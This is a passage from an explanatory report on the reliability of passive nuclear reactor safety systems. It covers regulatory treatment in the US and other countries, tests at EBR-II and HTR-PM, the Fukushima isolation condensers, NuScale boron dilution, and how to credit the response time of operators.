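A more serious difficulty is that the calculation needs a failure probability for the passive systems, which is the number in doubt. If the passive systems in the first example actually fail on one demand in 200, core damage occurs once in 2,000 years, five times the permitted frequency, even though the calculation showed that the plant met the limit. An unreliable pump prevents about 4.5 core-damage accidents in 100,000 reactor-years if the passive systems are as good as estimated, and about 45 if they are ten times worse. This is why the NRC staff's doubts about the passive systems made the active ones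 more important. The staff also asked designers to estimate how far the results might vary, and some of the five reasons for oversight don't depend on the calculation.

EPRI had proposed a figure of 1 in a million for large releases, but the Commission later gave up trying to define a "large release", so the staff had to discuss alternatives with the designers. The Commission had already approved a different limit, that the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents.

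Important systems without full safety classification receive lighter oversight than those with it. For each one, the designer specifies what it must do, how reliably, and how much of the time it must be ready. The operator may then meet those targets through maintenance and testing, or through simple limits on running the plant while the system is out of service. EPRI didn't propose general reliability figures for these systems, so each designer had to derive figures from the plant's own risk assessment.

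### The trouble with weak forces

A ten-metre column of water exerts about one atmosphere of pressure, which is enough to move a lot of water through an open pipe but may not free a stuck valve. The NRC staff worried that a check valve in a gravity-fed line might stay partly shut where a pump would force it open, and operating experience already suggested that check valves were less reliable than expected.

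The staff responded by changing how the valves counted under the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. US regulators had generally excused passive parts of fluid systems, such as pipes, because they rarely fail, and had usually treated check valves as passive too. But an IAEA paper had found that check valves tested about once a year fail at rates closer to those of active components. The paper's range for active components works out at about 300 to 2,600 failures a year for every 10,000 components, compared with fewer than 1 for passive components.

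The NRC decided to treat check valves in passive safety systems as active, so designers have to show that the plant can cope if one fails. A designer can get an exemption with test or operating data showing that a particular valve fails no more than about once in 10,000 years. The staff gave the accumulator valves as an example of a possible exemption, because falling reactor pressure eventually leaves a large pressure difference to force them open.

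EPRI objected that well-designed valves would be extremely reliable and that designers need not assume one would fail. The NRC staff pointed out that this seemed inconsistent with an industry standard EPRI had earlier endorsed, which classed check valves as active if they had to move. The staff's position seems better because it allowed a designer to treat a valve as passive based on the evidence for that valve, regardless of its label.

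Gas can also interfere with passive cooling. In a condenser, steam turns to water on cool tubes and more steam flows in to take its place, but air and hydrogen don't condense, so they can collect there until they block the flow. WENRA notes that designers may be able to vent the gas. In Russia's AES-2006 reactor, air from the containment could reach the heat exchangers when two passive cooling systems ran together. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Survey on the Regulatory Practice to Assess Passive Safety Systems* (2019), the applicant built a test rig to show that enough cooling remained.

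Natural circulation also weakens as it cools the reactor, because the flow depends on the temperature difference between the hot and cold parts of the loop, and cooling reduces that difference. A calculation showing good flow in the first hour therefore doesn't show that the system will work for its whole mission. Some designs have to open the reactor's coolant system permanently to get enough driving force, which removes one of the barriers between the fuel and the environment.

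External conditions matter more for a passive system than for a pumped one. The performance of a passive system that releases heat to the air depends on the air's temperature and humidity. A fire could heat the wrong part of a loop, and an earthquake could bend a pipe. Designers can often deal with such hazards in active systems by choosing equipment that withstands them, but with a passive system they must also check that the conditions that drive the flow still exist afterwards.

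WENRA is mainly concerned that passive systems work only in a narrow range of conditions. At the boundary of that range there may be a "cliff edge", where a small change in one condition causes the safety function to fail altogether. Designers normally protect against cliff edges by leaving a margin, but a narrow range leaves less room for one. The conditions can also drift as the plant ages, so WENRA wants operators to monitor the important ones from day to day.

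The obvious remedy is testing, but it is difficult to reproduce the conditions of a real accident:

- Gravity, friction and heat loss don't all shrink in proportion in a small test rig, so a good result there may not carry over to the full-sized plant.
- Separate tests of each part can miss effects that appear only in combination. For instance, temperature changes the volume of trapped gas, which changes the flow.
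- An explosive valve can fire only once, so nobody can test the particular valve that will have to work.
- The computer models that fill the gaps may themselves lack experimental support at such low pressures and flows.

One regulator told the Nuclear Energy Agency that the uncertainty in a calculated driving force can be about as large as the force itself. In that case, the calculation may not rule out that the water hardly flows at all.

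The NRC responded partly by requiring designs that operators can test. Where practicable, operators should be able to test valves every three months, and to test important check valves with water flowing in both directions. They must also confirm that a check valve's moving part moves.

### The designers' case

Passive systems have considerable advantages, most of which regulators acknowledge. In its answer to the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey, the US regulator said that 40 years of reactor risk studies had repeatedly identified three sources of trouble in active plants: failures of safety systems, the dependence of those systems on electricity, cooling water and compressed air, and the need for operators to diagnose the accident correctly. Passive systems could remove the need for outside supplies and for the operators' diagnosis. Hungary's regulator adds in its guidance that simpler systems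 are easier to analyse, build and maintain.

A strong argument for passive systems is that water still runs downhill when a power cut stops every pump in the plant. WENRA also recognises that passive systems give operators more time if the plant loses all AC power or can no longer pass heat to its usual source of cooling water.

The argument for passive systems is weaker on human error. They leave operators fewer things to get wrong during an accident, but people still build and maintain them. A worker might leave debris in a pipe or a valve in the wrong position, and a gravity-driven flow may be less able to overcome the mistake than a pumped one. The NRC wanted motor-operated valves in safety systems to be able, where practicable, to recover from being left in the wrong position.

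Having fewer moving parts doesn't guarantee that passive systems are independent of each other. For example, trapped gas could disable two passive cooling systems. WENRA asks for particular attention to such shared weaknesses when a designer credits passive systems at more than one level of defence in depth.

### What the designs could leave out

The passive designs of the 1990s omitted or downgraded several things that the NRC expected in other plants.

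| Usual expectation | Passive designs | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Two off-site power circuits available during operation | One circuit, with a second for long outages | The plant can cope for 72 hours without AC power |
| An alternative AC source in case normal and emergency supplies fail (preferred in other new designs) | None | Same |
| Safety-grade emergency generators and power distribution | Non-safety-grade equipment | The passive systems don't run on AC power |
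| Safety-grade systems that can cool a pressurised water reactor to about 93 °C within 36 hours | Safety-grade cooling to about 216 °C, with non-safety systems for the rest | The fuel and coolant system are safe at the higher temperature |

The electrical omissions are a clear example of substitution. Crutchfield records the NRC staff's view that a plant with one off-site circuit would probably lose outside power more often and take longer to restore it. EPRI set the overall reliability of the emergency generators at 0.9, which was lower than the staff usually saw in the safety-grade generators of existing plants. The corresponding failure probability, about 0.1, is the value used in LOPA for an operator responding to an alarm. EPRI also suggested that owners might use the generators to sell electricity when demand was high. The staff thought both the lower reliability and the commercial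 use could make a total loss of AC power more likely.

The designers therefore accepted more frequent blackouts in return for a plant that could better withstand them. The NRC did not approve this trade on the 72-hour claim alone. It decided to examine the missing circuit, the generators and the rest of the electrical system under the same process as other non-safety equipment, and to impose oversight on any part that proved important to risk.

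Passive cooling can't bring the reactor below the boiling point of the water in the pool, so the designs could not meet the temperature limit in the old guidance with safety-grade systems alone. The NRC staff found that the guidance was meant to let people inspect and repair a damaged plant. They decided that a hotter reactor could still be safe for a long time if the chain reaction had stopped, the heat was being removed and the radioactive material was contained. Non-safety systems could then cool it further for repairs. The staff accepted this on condition that the passive systems performed acceptably and that there was oversight of the active systems needed later.

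A more recent dispute was over whether the single-failure criterion applied to valves meant to stop the NuScale small reactor's emergency cooling from starting by mistake. The Commission ruled on this in 2019, and a commenter on later NRC rules took the decision to mean that the staff shouldn't apply fixed design rules where risk analysis shows them to be unnecessary. On that reading, a designer could avoid having to assume a single failure by showing that the assumption made little difference to risk. In the 1990s, the NRC had instead asked for reliability data on individual valves.

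### Other countries' rules

WENRA's 2018 position is that regulators should have similar safety expectations for passive and active systems, although designers may need different methods to show that they meet them. For a passive system, designers still have to consider single failures and common-cause failures, and show that the system works in all the relevant accidents and hazards.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, surveyed regulators in nine countries: Finland, Germany, Hungary, Korea, Poland, Russia, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several have rules that favour passive systems, and others encourage them without requiring them. But the regulators reported treating passive and active systems alike on safety classification, protection against external hazards, operating limits, and testing before and during operation. The main practical difference was that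 some regulators expected more experimental evidence for passive systems, whereas they might accept calculations for active ones.

The countries disagreed most about the single-failure criterion.

| Country | Treatment of passive components |
|---|---|
| Finland | Removal of the core's remaining heat normally has to survive two components being unavailable. One is enough for passive components that are very unlikely to fail. |
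| Russia | Designers must assume that a passive component can fail if it has moving parts, or if its failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or higher. |
| Hungary | Designers must consider a passive failure unless they can show that it is very unlikely or doesn't affect the safety function. |
| United States | The formal requirements are the same for active and passive systems. |

The US answer needs qualifying because the NRC had long excused most passive failures in fluid systems and made a special exception for check valves. Definitions also complicate the comparison. German rules prefer passive equipment, but they don't count a check valve as passive if it has to move during an accident. The German regulator noted that a cooling system of the kind in the survey might therefore have to meet the ordinary redundancy requirements.

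These answers describe the rules as regulators understood them, and don't show how strictly anyone applied them to a particular reactor. Some regulators also had little relevant experience. Korea's regulator had never reviewed a case of several different passive systems operating at the same time, and was still developing requirements for it.

### The new American rules

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. The NRC published a draft in October 2024, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025) reported broad agreement that several major topics needed revision. The final version, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes that it is optional, so designers can still apply under the older rules.

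Part 53 explicitly requires defence in depth. *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (eCFR, 2026) requires measures to compensate for uncertainty about the models, barriers, equipment and staff. For events other than design-basis accidents, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or administrative control, "no matter how robust". A designer therefore can't rely on a gravity-fed tank alone, however good the evidence for it, but the second measure could be another passive system or a human action instead of a pump.

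For design-basis accidents, the analysis may assume only that safety-related equipment and recognised human actions are available, which resembles the 1990s practice of giving no credit to non-safety pumps. Other equipment needed for defence in depth is classed as "non-safety-related but safety-significant" and must meet extra quality or testing requirements. This keeps the main idea of the 1990s policy, that equipment outside the design-basis analysis may still need oversight.

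Some commenters on the draft wanted the NRC to drop the ban on relying on a single feature because they thought it was a remnant of the single-failure criterion. The NRC replied in its published responses that the new requirement is more flexible. The older criterion requires a safety function to survive the failure of any one component. The new requirement prohibits resting the whole safety argument on one measure, so a plant can contain a component with no spare and still comply if something else would deal with the consequences of its failure. The NRC added the word "exclusively" to the final text to make this clear.

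The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the limit can force designers of reactors with strong inherent safety to add layers that increase complexity without materially changing the risk. The added complexity is a real drawback, since additional systems can interfere with existing ones. But *Part 53* is referring to the calculated risk, and the requirement exists in case the calculation is wrong. If a passive system is calculated to fail once in a million demands, a second layer appears to add almost no protection, but it adds a great deal if the true rate is once in a thousand.

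The rule is less clear about inherent characteristics, such as a core whose chain reaction slows as it heats up. The NRC says that the ban on relying on a single "engineered design feature" doesn't prevent designers from crediting such characteristics. One commenter said an inherent characteristic should be the sole protection only if tests showed it was at least as reliable as engineered equipment. The NRC said it agreed with this limit, but the rule allows designers to demonstrate performance through analysis, testing, operating experience or a combination of these, so a designer could argue that analysis alone is enough.

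Part 53 also sets no fixed limit on core damage. The NRC notes that the term may mean little for some reactors, such as those with molten fuel. Applicants may use the familiar metrics where they fit or propose their own metrics and targets, subject to NRC approval. For a reactor with a new kind of passive cooling, the NRC may therefore have to judge the applicant's proposed metrics and targets as well as the cooling system.

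## How well have passive systems worked in tests and accidents?

Part 53 lets designers demonstrate the performance of passive features through analysis, testing or operating experience. In the most persuasive tests, engineers deliberately disabled the active cooling on complete, working reactors. The evidence from accidents and design reviews is less reassuring.

### Two tests on one day in 1986

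Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a small American power plant that produced 62.5 MW of heat and about 20 MW of electricity. Its metal fuel was cooled by liquid sodium, and the core and main pumps sat in a large pool of it. When a reactor loses coolant flow, it normally scrams, dropping control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. On 3 April 1986, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory bypassed the signals that would have triggered this scram and cut the flow at full power. They then ran a second test from full power, in which they stopped the pool from passing its heat to the steam plant.

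The reactor shut itself down both times. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) attributes this mainly to thermal expansion. As the sodium gets hotter, the core and its supports expand, so more neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies away.

In the first test, the engineers cut the power to the primary and secondary pumps to simulate a total loss of AC power, and the pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. Calculations predicted that the hottest fuel cladding could reach 802°C after allowing for uncertainty, well above the plant's usual limit of 715°C for such events. To justify exceeding this limit, the team had heated fuel in furnaces and then run one assembly hot inside the reactor until its cladding failed, which released only some gas. During the test, the coolant temperatures agreed well with the predictions,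 and the core was not damaged.

The second test was milder. The engineers stopped the secondary sodium loop and kept the emergency coolers from opening. As the power falls to zero, the cooling fuel adds 0.30 "dollars" of reactivity, a measure of how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. Each extra degree Fahrenheit in the sodium entering the core removes 0.004 dollars, so the reactor should shut down after the sodium warms by 0.30 / 0.004 = 75°F, or about 42°C. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value. The normal scram signals were still connected, but the power fell so quickly that nothing triggered them.

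These results are strong evidence because the team predicted them in advance. It ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7% power, and compared the measurements from each with the calculations before moving on to a harder test.

But the reactor had help from equipment that kept coolant flowing. In the full-power blackout test, a small auxiliary pump kept running on a battery. In the other full-power loss-of-flow tests that pump was off, but the controls slowed the main pumps over at least 300 seconds to imitate a plant with heavier pumps. In one of these, the predicted peak was only 672°C. If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram, so the team installed a special scram triggered by high temperature. The 95-second run-down depended on new controllers that kept each pump connected to its spinning generator set. Anyone who credits this kind of shutdown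 therefore also credits the pumps' momentum and has to maintain the equipment that preserves it.

The tests also didn't cover a control rod moving out of the core. Planchon and colleagues calculated that withdrawing a rod could easily overpower the natural shutdown, so they disconnected the motors that could do this. The result doesn't apply to every sodium-cooled reactor either. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs hotter than metal fuel, and its response to the same accidents tends to be much less favourable.

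### A commercial reactor without cooling

The HTR-PM in Shandong, China, is much larger, with two reactor modules each designed to produce 250 MW of heat. Helium cools a bed of billiard-ball-sized fuel spheres, each containing thousands of coated uranium particles. Researchers from Tsinghua University tested one module in August 2023 and the other in September, both at 200 MW, and published the results in the journal *Joule* in 2024.

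In the passive cooling test at China's Shidaowan pebble bed reactor, the test team switched off the power to the helium blowers and the feedwater pumps. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article from GRS, Germany's reactor-safety research organisation, adds that they isolated the steam generators, which closed the usual route for removing heat. Duckett's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* reports that temperatures rose to about 900°C, then fell and levelled off over 50 hours of monitoring. The limit for the fuel particles is 1,620°C. Duckett doesn't specify which part of the reactor reached 900°C, so the difference between the two temperatures isn't necessarily the fuel's safety margin.

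The design works because the core produces little heat for its size. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* gives the core's power density as 3.2 MW per cubic metre, about a thirtieth of that in a pressurised water reactor. After shutdown, the remaining heat can escape through the vessel wall to a surrounding cooling system. The researchers acknowledged that electricity from the plant still costs about 20% more than electricity from commercial pressurised water reactors.

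The tests showed that the modules can get rid of their remaining heat without blowers or pumps once the chain reaction has stopped. They didn't show that the reaction would stop without the control rods, because the rods dropped as usual. The operators also controlled the helium pressure throughout, so the tests didn't reproduce a large leak. And a module running at its full 250 MW would have had about a quarter more heat to lose.

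GRS says simple calculations can show that passive cooling would also be enough after a loss of helium. It is more concerned about air or water entering the core. The steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the reactor, so a broken tube would let water in. The water could speed up the chain reaction, corrode the graphite and open the safety valves. GRS, like the IAEA, therefore rejects the label "inherently safe" for the reactor as a whole.

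Tests on smaller reactors fill some of these gaps. *Preparation, conduct, and experimental results of the AVR loss-of-coolant accident simulation test* describes simulated loss-of-coolant conditions without emergency cooling in Germany's 46 MW pebble-bed AVR. In *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR*, Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) report stopping the core cooling of a 30 MW reactor in Japan at full power. That test is part of a series that examines what happens when the reactor doesn't scram, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*. But small cores lose heat more easily than large ones, so a designer still needs calculations to apply these results to a reactor the size of the HTR-PM.

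### Fukushima's isolation condensers

Unit 1 at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had two passive cooling systems called isolation condensers, A and B. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back down by gravity.

*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the government investigation's interim report, records that both condensers started automatically at 14:52, after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The reactor pressure dropped from over 70 atmospheres to about 45. The operators judged that the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour and stopped both condensers at 15:03, though some operators later told a parliamentary commission that they had been checking for a leak. From about 15:17 they used only condenser A, opening and closing a single valve three times to keep the pressure steady.

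Then the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. The condensers needed no pumps, but the steam had to pass through valves, and the valves depended on electricity in an unfortunate way:

1. Each condenser had four motor-operated valves, two inside the containment and two outside. In standby, three were open and one, on the return line, was shut. Opening that one started the condenser.
2. A broken condenser pipe could let radioactive steam escape. A detection circuit therefore monitored the pipes and ordered the valves to close if it registered a rupture.
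3. The circuit ran on direct current (DC). If it lost power, it sent the same order to close, as a "fail-safe".
4. Any valve whose motor still had power then started to close. The motors inside the containment used alternating current (AC), so those valves could move if the DC supply failed first.
5. When the motors lost power too, the valves stopped wherever they happened to be, and nobody could move them from the control room.

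The positions of the valves therefore depended on the order in which floodwater reached the electrical panels. The parliamentary commission had argued that AC power could not have kept running after the DC supply failed. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, found that this was possible and fitted the pattern of flooding, but couldn't confirm that it had happened. It estimated that each condenser had one valve shut outside the containment. Inside the containment, condenser B's valves were still open, and the position of condenser A's was unclear. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves had closed almost completely and that the condensers then stopped working.

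Closing the valves was "fail-safe" for a leaking or ruptured pipe, but it was the wrong response for a reactor that had just lost its other cooling. Anyone who credits a fail-safe feature has to identify which accidents it is safe for.

The power failure also disabled the instruments that monitored the condensers, so the operators did not know whether the condensers were working. This uncertainty was itself dangerous, because people who think a backup may be running have less reason to hurry to start another.

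Natural circulation had cooled the reactor quickly whenever the valves were open, so the accident doesn't show that natural circulation is unreliable. But the flood that disabled the active systems also disabled the condensers.

### NuScale's diluted water

NuScale, a small American reactor, avoids the problem at Fukushima because its emergency cooling valves open when the power fails. It has three vent valves and two recirculation valves, and cooling works if at least one of each opens. Steam from the reactor then condenses on the inside of a steel containment vessel that stands in a pool of water, and the condensed water flows back to the core.

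This process also creates a hazard because it dilutes the boron in part of the cooling water. As in the AP1000, this boron helps keep the chain reaction stopped. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into nearly pure water. Some of this collects in the downcomer, the space through which water returns to the bottom of the core. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that advises the NRC, warned in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) that within a few hours the boron there could fall below the level needed to prevent a chain reaction.

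As long as the water stays in the downcomer, the core remains covered and shut down. The danger comes when something sweeps the diluted water into the core all at once. The chain reaction could then restart quickly and damage the fuel. An operator could cause this while trying to help. March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, described three ways it might happen:

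- Someone adds water to the containment and the chain reaction restarts. Bubbles in the core raise the water level until water spills over into the downcomer, which restores the circulation and draws in more diluted water.
- The same action leaves the core shut down at first, but the rising water eventually restores circulation anyway and pushes the diluted water in.
- The operators add borated water above the core, but pockets of diluted water remain around the steam generators until the circulation resumes.

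March-Leuba, a member of the committee, thought that neither NuScale nor the NRC staff had evaluated most of these scenarios.

NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016. According to NRC correspondence, in February 2020 the company recorded shortcomings in how it had followed up its own list of important physical effects, after the committee had raised the problem at its meetings. NuScale then added holes to the design's riser, the chimney above the core, so that borated water could mix into the downcomer. But once the emergency valves opened, the water level fell below the holes.

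Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. The NRC staff concluded that no core damage would result and that the risk assessment didn't need updating. A dissent in the NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* called the changes inadequate and warned of catastrophic core damage. Earlier in 2020, the advisory committee had said it couldn't reach a final conclusion on safety until the issue was resolved (NRC, *NuScale Area of Focus*, 2020). In July it supported certification but wanted a proven recovery strategy and an updated risk assessment before anyone was licensed to build and operate the plant.

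The committee's complaint about the risk assessment seems right, because the calculated risk was very low but the model contained no boron-dilution accidents.

NuScale's next design, the US460, has extra holes and slots at several heights in the riser, and baskets in the containment holding boron that dissolves into the returning water. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025) that these changes had resolved the problem. The lowest calculated margin against a restart was still small, although NuScale had made several cautious assumptions. The committee recommended that NuScale quantify how cautious these assumptions were and show an adequate margin for each new load of fuel.

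### Failure when nothing is broken

A passive system can also fail even when every valve is open and every pipe is intact, if the natural flow is too weak to carry the heat away. Analysts call this functional failure. Ordinary reliability data don't capture it, since they count broken components.

RMPS, a European research project of the early 2000s, developed a method for estimating its probability. In outline, the analysts:

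1. define success, for example keeping the fuel below a certain temperature for 72 hours
2. list the quantities that could weaken the flow, such as trapped gas, friction, heat losses and the temperature of the pool
3. give each quantity a range of values and a probability for each part of the range, using data where they exist and expert judgement elsewhere
4. pick a random value for each, simulate the accident, and record whether the system succeeds
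5. repeat this many times, and take the proportion of failed runs as the probability of functional failure

Analysts then add that probability to the plant's risk assessment, alongside the chance that a valve sticks. The simulations are slow, and if the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, it would take about 100,000 runs to see ten failures. Analysts therefore often fit a faster approximation to fewer runs, which adds some error.

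The third step has the greatest influence on the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is predicted to remove 30% more heat than it needs to, and that the error in this prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The system fails if its performance falls at least three standard deviations below the prediction, which has a probability of about 1 in 740. If the standard deviation is 15 points instead, the system fails at two standard deviations below, and the probability rises to about 1 in 44. Experts could easily disagree about whether 10 or 15 points is right, and the choice changes the estimated probability of failure by a factor of about 17.

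In *Valutazione della risposta di sistemi attivi e passivi a fronte di sequenze*, a study for Italy's energy research agency, Burgazzi, Davidovich and colleagues (2012) consider the reliability of passive systems an open problem for this reason. They also compare the AP1000 with the EPR, a European reactor that relies on four separate sets of active cooling equipment. For a total loss of AC power, the estimated frequency of core damage was around 1 in 10 million a year for both reactors.

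Burgazzi and colleagues concluded that passive systems are about as safe as active ones, or even less safe. The EPR, an active design, matches the passive AP1000 through heavy redundancy, which makes the plant more complex and leaves it exposed to common-cause failures. This comparison is a good reason to doubt that passive systems are always more reliable. It can't settle which plant is safer, because both safety estimates come from models, and the AP1000 estimate depends on how well its model represents weak natural flows.

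### What a few successes can prove

To see whether tests could replace these estimates, suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands. It then passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The table shows the highest failure probability that this rule does not reject.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest PFD not ruled out |
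|---|---|
| 2 (as at HTR-PM) | 78% |
| 19 (as in the EBR-II loss-of-flow series) | 15% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A system that failed on one demand in ten would pass two tests 81% of the time. Establishing a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 10,000 through weekly tests would take nearly 600 years, and a single failure would mean starting again with a larger target number of tests.

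Engineers can fairly object that this treats reactor tests like coin tosses. Metal expands whenever it gets hot, and EBR-II's 19 tests confirmed a physical model that supports predictions about untested conditions. That makes the tests much better evidence than the table suggests. But the model has to include whatever could go wrong, and the tests have to resemble the accidents in which the system would be needed. Trained teams ran the EBR-II tests to detailed procedures, after checking the equipment. Unit 1's condensers also started every time they were needed in the 45 minutes before the tsunami, and further tests with the power on would probably have succeeded too.

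## When may a slow response by people or portable equipment be credited?

At Fukushima, the operators of Unit 1 had to find out that the condensers had stopped before they had a clear reason to replace them. Any backup that depends on people can lose time in this way. Engineers can credit a slow response only if the time it requires is shorter than the time available, with some margin. The time required has five parts:

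1. **Detection:** an instrument or a person notices that something is wrong.
2. **Diagnosis:** the staff work out what has happened.
3. **Decision:** somebody chooses a response and orders it.
4. **Action:** people collect equipment, travel to the right place and operate it.
5. **Effect:** the response starts to work, for example when water from a pump reaches the fuel.

The NRC's guidance on fires in US nuclear plants, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), divides the time differently, counting the decision as part of diagnosis. It also measures the time available from when operators receive a cue, such as an alarm, so a late alarm shortens the time available. Either method works if the time available and the time required are measured from the same moment. An analyst who measures the time available from the fault but the time required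 from the alarm leaves out the delay between the fault and the alarm.

### How often would help come too late?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew takes 20 minutes in half of all cases and longer in the other half. Response times often have a long tail, because a task can take much longer than usual but can't take less than no time. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. With a spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of responses take between 12 and 33 minutes. The chance of being late is

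1 − Φ(ln(time available / median time) / spread)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If 40 minutes are available, ln(40/20) / 0.5 is about 1.39, and 8% of the curve lies above that.

| Time available | Chance that the response comes too late |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 8% |
| 64 minutes | 1% |
| 94 minutes | 0.1% |

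An analyst who compared only the typical response time with the time available would credit this crew if it had 21 minutes, even though it would be late almost half the time. The crew would need about 38 minutes to reach the failure probability of 0.1 used in LOPA for an operator responding to an alarm, even if it never made a mistake. It could also arrive on time and open the wrong valve, so these percentages are the minimum failure probabilities an analyst should assume.

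The spread matters as much as the median. With 40 minutes available, a crew with the same median would be late 1% of the time if the spread were 0.3 and 19% of the time if it were 0.8. A rule that the time available must be double the typical time therefore gives much less protection for an unpredictable task than for a routine one.

### What a drill leaves out

The obvious way to measure how long a task takes is to have a crew do it. The NRC calls an action feasible if a crew can do it in time, and reliable if different crews can do it in time repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

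Drills tend to be easier than emergencies. In a real fire, smoke and noise may slow people down, a door may be locked, or the operator may be at the far end of the plant. In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much time to add for such problems. In one of their examples, a fire threatened a plant's cooling-water system, and two operators had to help the control room switch to a second set of equipment and protect it from false signals caused by burning cables.

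| Step | Assumed drill time (minutes) | Experts' estimates for a real fire (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 | 5 |
| Operators reach the control room and get instructions | 3 | 3–5 |
| Operators travel to their posts and call in by radio | 4 | 4–7 |
| Control room switches to the second set of equipment | 1 | 1–2 |
| One operator cuts the power to three valves | 3 | 4.5–6 |
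| The other closes a valve by hand | 4 | 5–14 |
| First operator goes to another room and disconnects a pump | 3 | 3–7 |
| Control room confirms that everything is in order | 1 | 1–2 |
| **Whole response** | **24** | **28–46** |

The experts disagreed most about closing the valve by hand in a room where sprinklers might have wet the floor. On average, they increased the total by a little under half. If a real emergency raised the median in the earlier example by half, from 20 minutes to 30, the crew with 40 minutes available would be late 28% of the time instead of 8%.

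The panel concluded that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in a drill. It expected this to give "high confidence of a low probability of failure", but it assumed a demanding drill, in which operators start as far away as is reasonable and wear breathing apparatus if they might need it. The plant also shouldn't choose its most recently trained crew and let it prepare.

Even with a good drill, a factor of two may be too low when operators have to diagnose a problem. In an earlier exercise, the experts considered a crew that had to notice that relief valves had opened by mistake and pull fuses to close them. All six experts more than doubled the time, and one multiplied it by 6.6. This is weak evidence because they were in a hurry and could not revise their figures, but every estimate supports a larger margin. The final guidance includes the factor of two as an illustration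 and doesn't require it in every case.

### Thirty minutes without people

Regulators can avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring that safety not depend on people acting quickly. In principle EDS.11 of its 2026 draft, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically for all fast-acting faults and to deliver the safety function without human intervention. For power reactors, no critical safety function should need human action for about 30 minutes after the fault, unless the plant's owner can justify an exception. ONR describes this as internationally accepted practice.

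The 30-minute requirement applies to the automatic equipment and doesn't establish that people will succeed afterwards. If harm became unavoidable at 30 minutes, the crew in the first example would be late 21% of the time. A designer who relies on people after the first half hour still has to show how long they need and how long they have.

ONR also wants designs that let operators start a safety system but not cancel its correct actions. It can be hard for designers to decide in advance which automatic actions operators shouldn't be able to stop. At Fukushima, for example, operators apparently stopped the condensers to stay within a cooling limit.

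The US standard ANS-58.8 covers the timing of operator actions. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, it sets time requirements that an action must meet to be credited in the safety analysis, and helps designers decide which actions to automate. The 1994 edition deliberately specified longer times than its drafters expected operators to need in practice.

### Operators as a backup for software

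People can be useful because they don't run the same software as the system they back up. Many nuclear plants have replaced older protection equipment with digital systems, in which one design defect can disable every redundant channel at once. *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), or Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9, describes how NRC staff should review a plant's defences against such a common-cause failure. The plant may credit an existing system, a new system of a different kind, or an operator acting by hand.

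The reviewer should accept a manual action if the application meets four criteria:

- The applicant has validated the action as feasible and reliable through a recognised human-factors process.
- The equipment that supports the action is unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system.
- The operator can reach the equipment during the event, and it is of adequate quality and works under the expected conditions.
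- The displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its operating limits.

The second criterion covers everything between the operator and the valve. If the signal from a manual switch passes through the failed computer, the operator can't use the switch to control the valve. The NRC therefore advises connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the defect could affect. The displays also have to be independent of the failed system, since an operator who sees normal readings on its screen has no reason to act.

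These criteria set no fixed time limit, but the action has to come early enough to deal with the event. The NRC lets plants judge this with realistic calculations, instead of the pessimistic ones normally used for design-basis accidents, because it has treated common-cause failures of digital systems as beyond the design basis since 1993. Realistic calculations often show more time before the fuel is damaged, which can decide whether an operator qualifies. They also remove a hidden margin, so the estimate of how long the crew needs has to be sound.

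US policy has become more open to this kind of credit. In 2023 the Commission approved, with edits, a staff proposal to let plants use risk analysis to decide how much diversity they need. The proposal included the option of having no second automatic system.

The NRC has been more cautious about work outside the control room. When it issued guidance on crediting operators in these analyses, commenters asked it to allow credit for actions in other parts of the plant and actions outside the emergency procedures. The staff did not change the guidance, according to the NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014). The 2024 position lets reviewers consider equipment outside the control room, but the applicant has to show that it will be reliable, available and accessible during the event.

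### Replacing a fire barrier with a person

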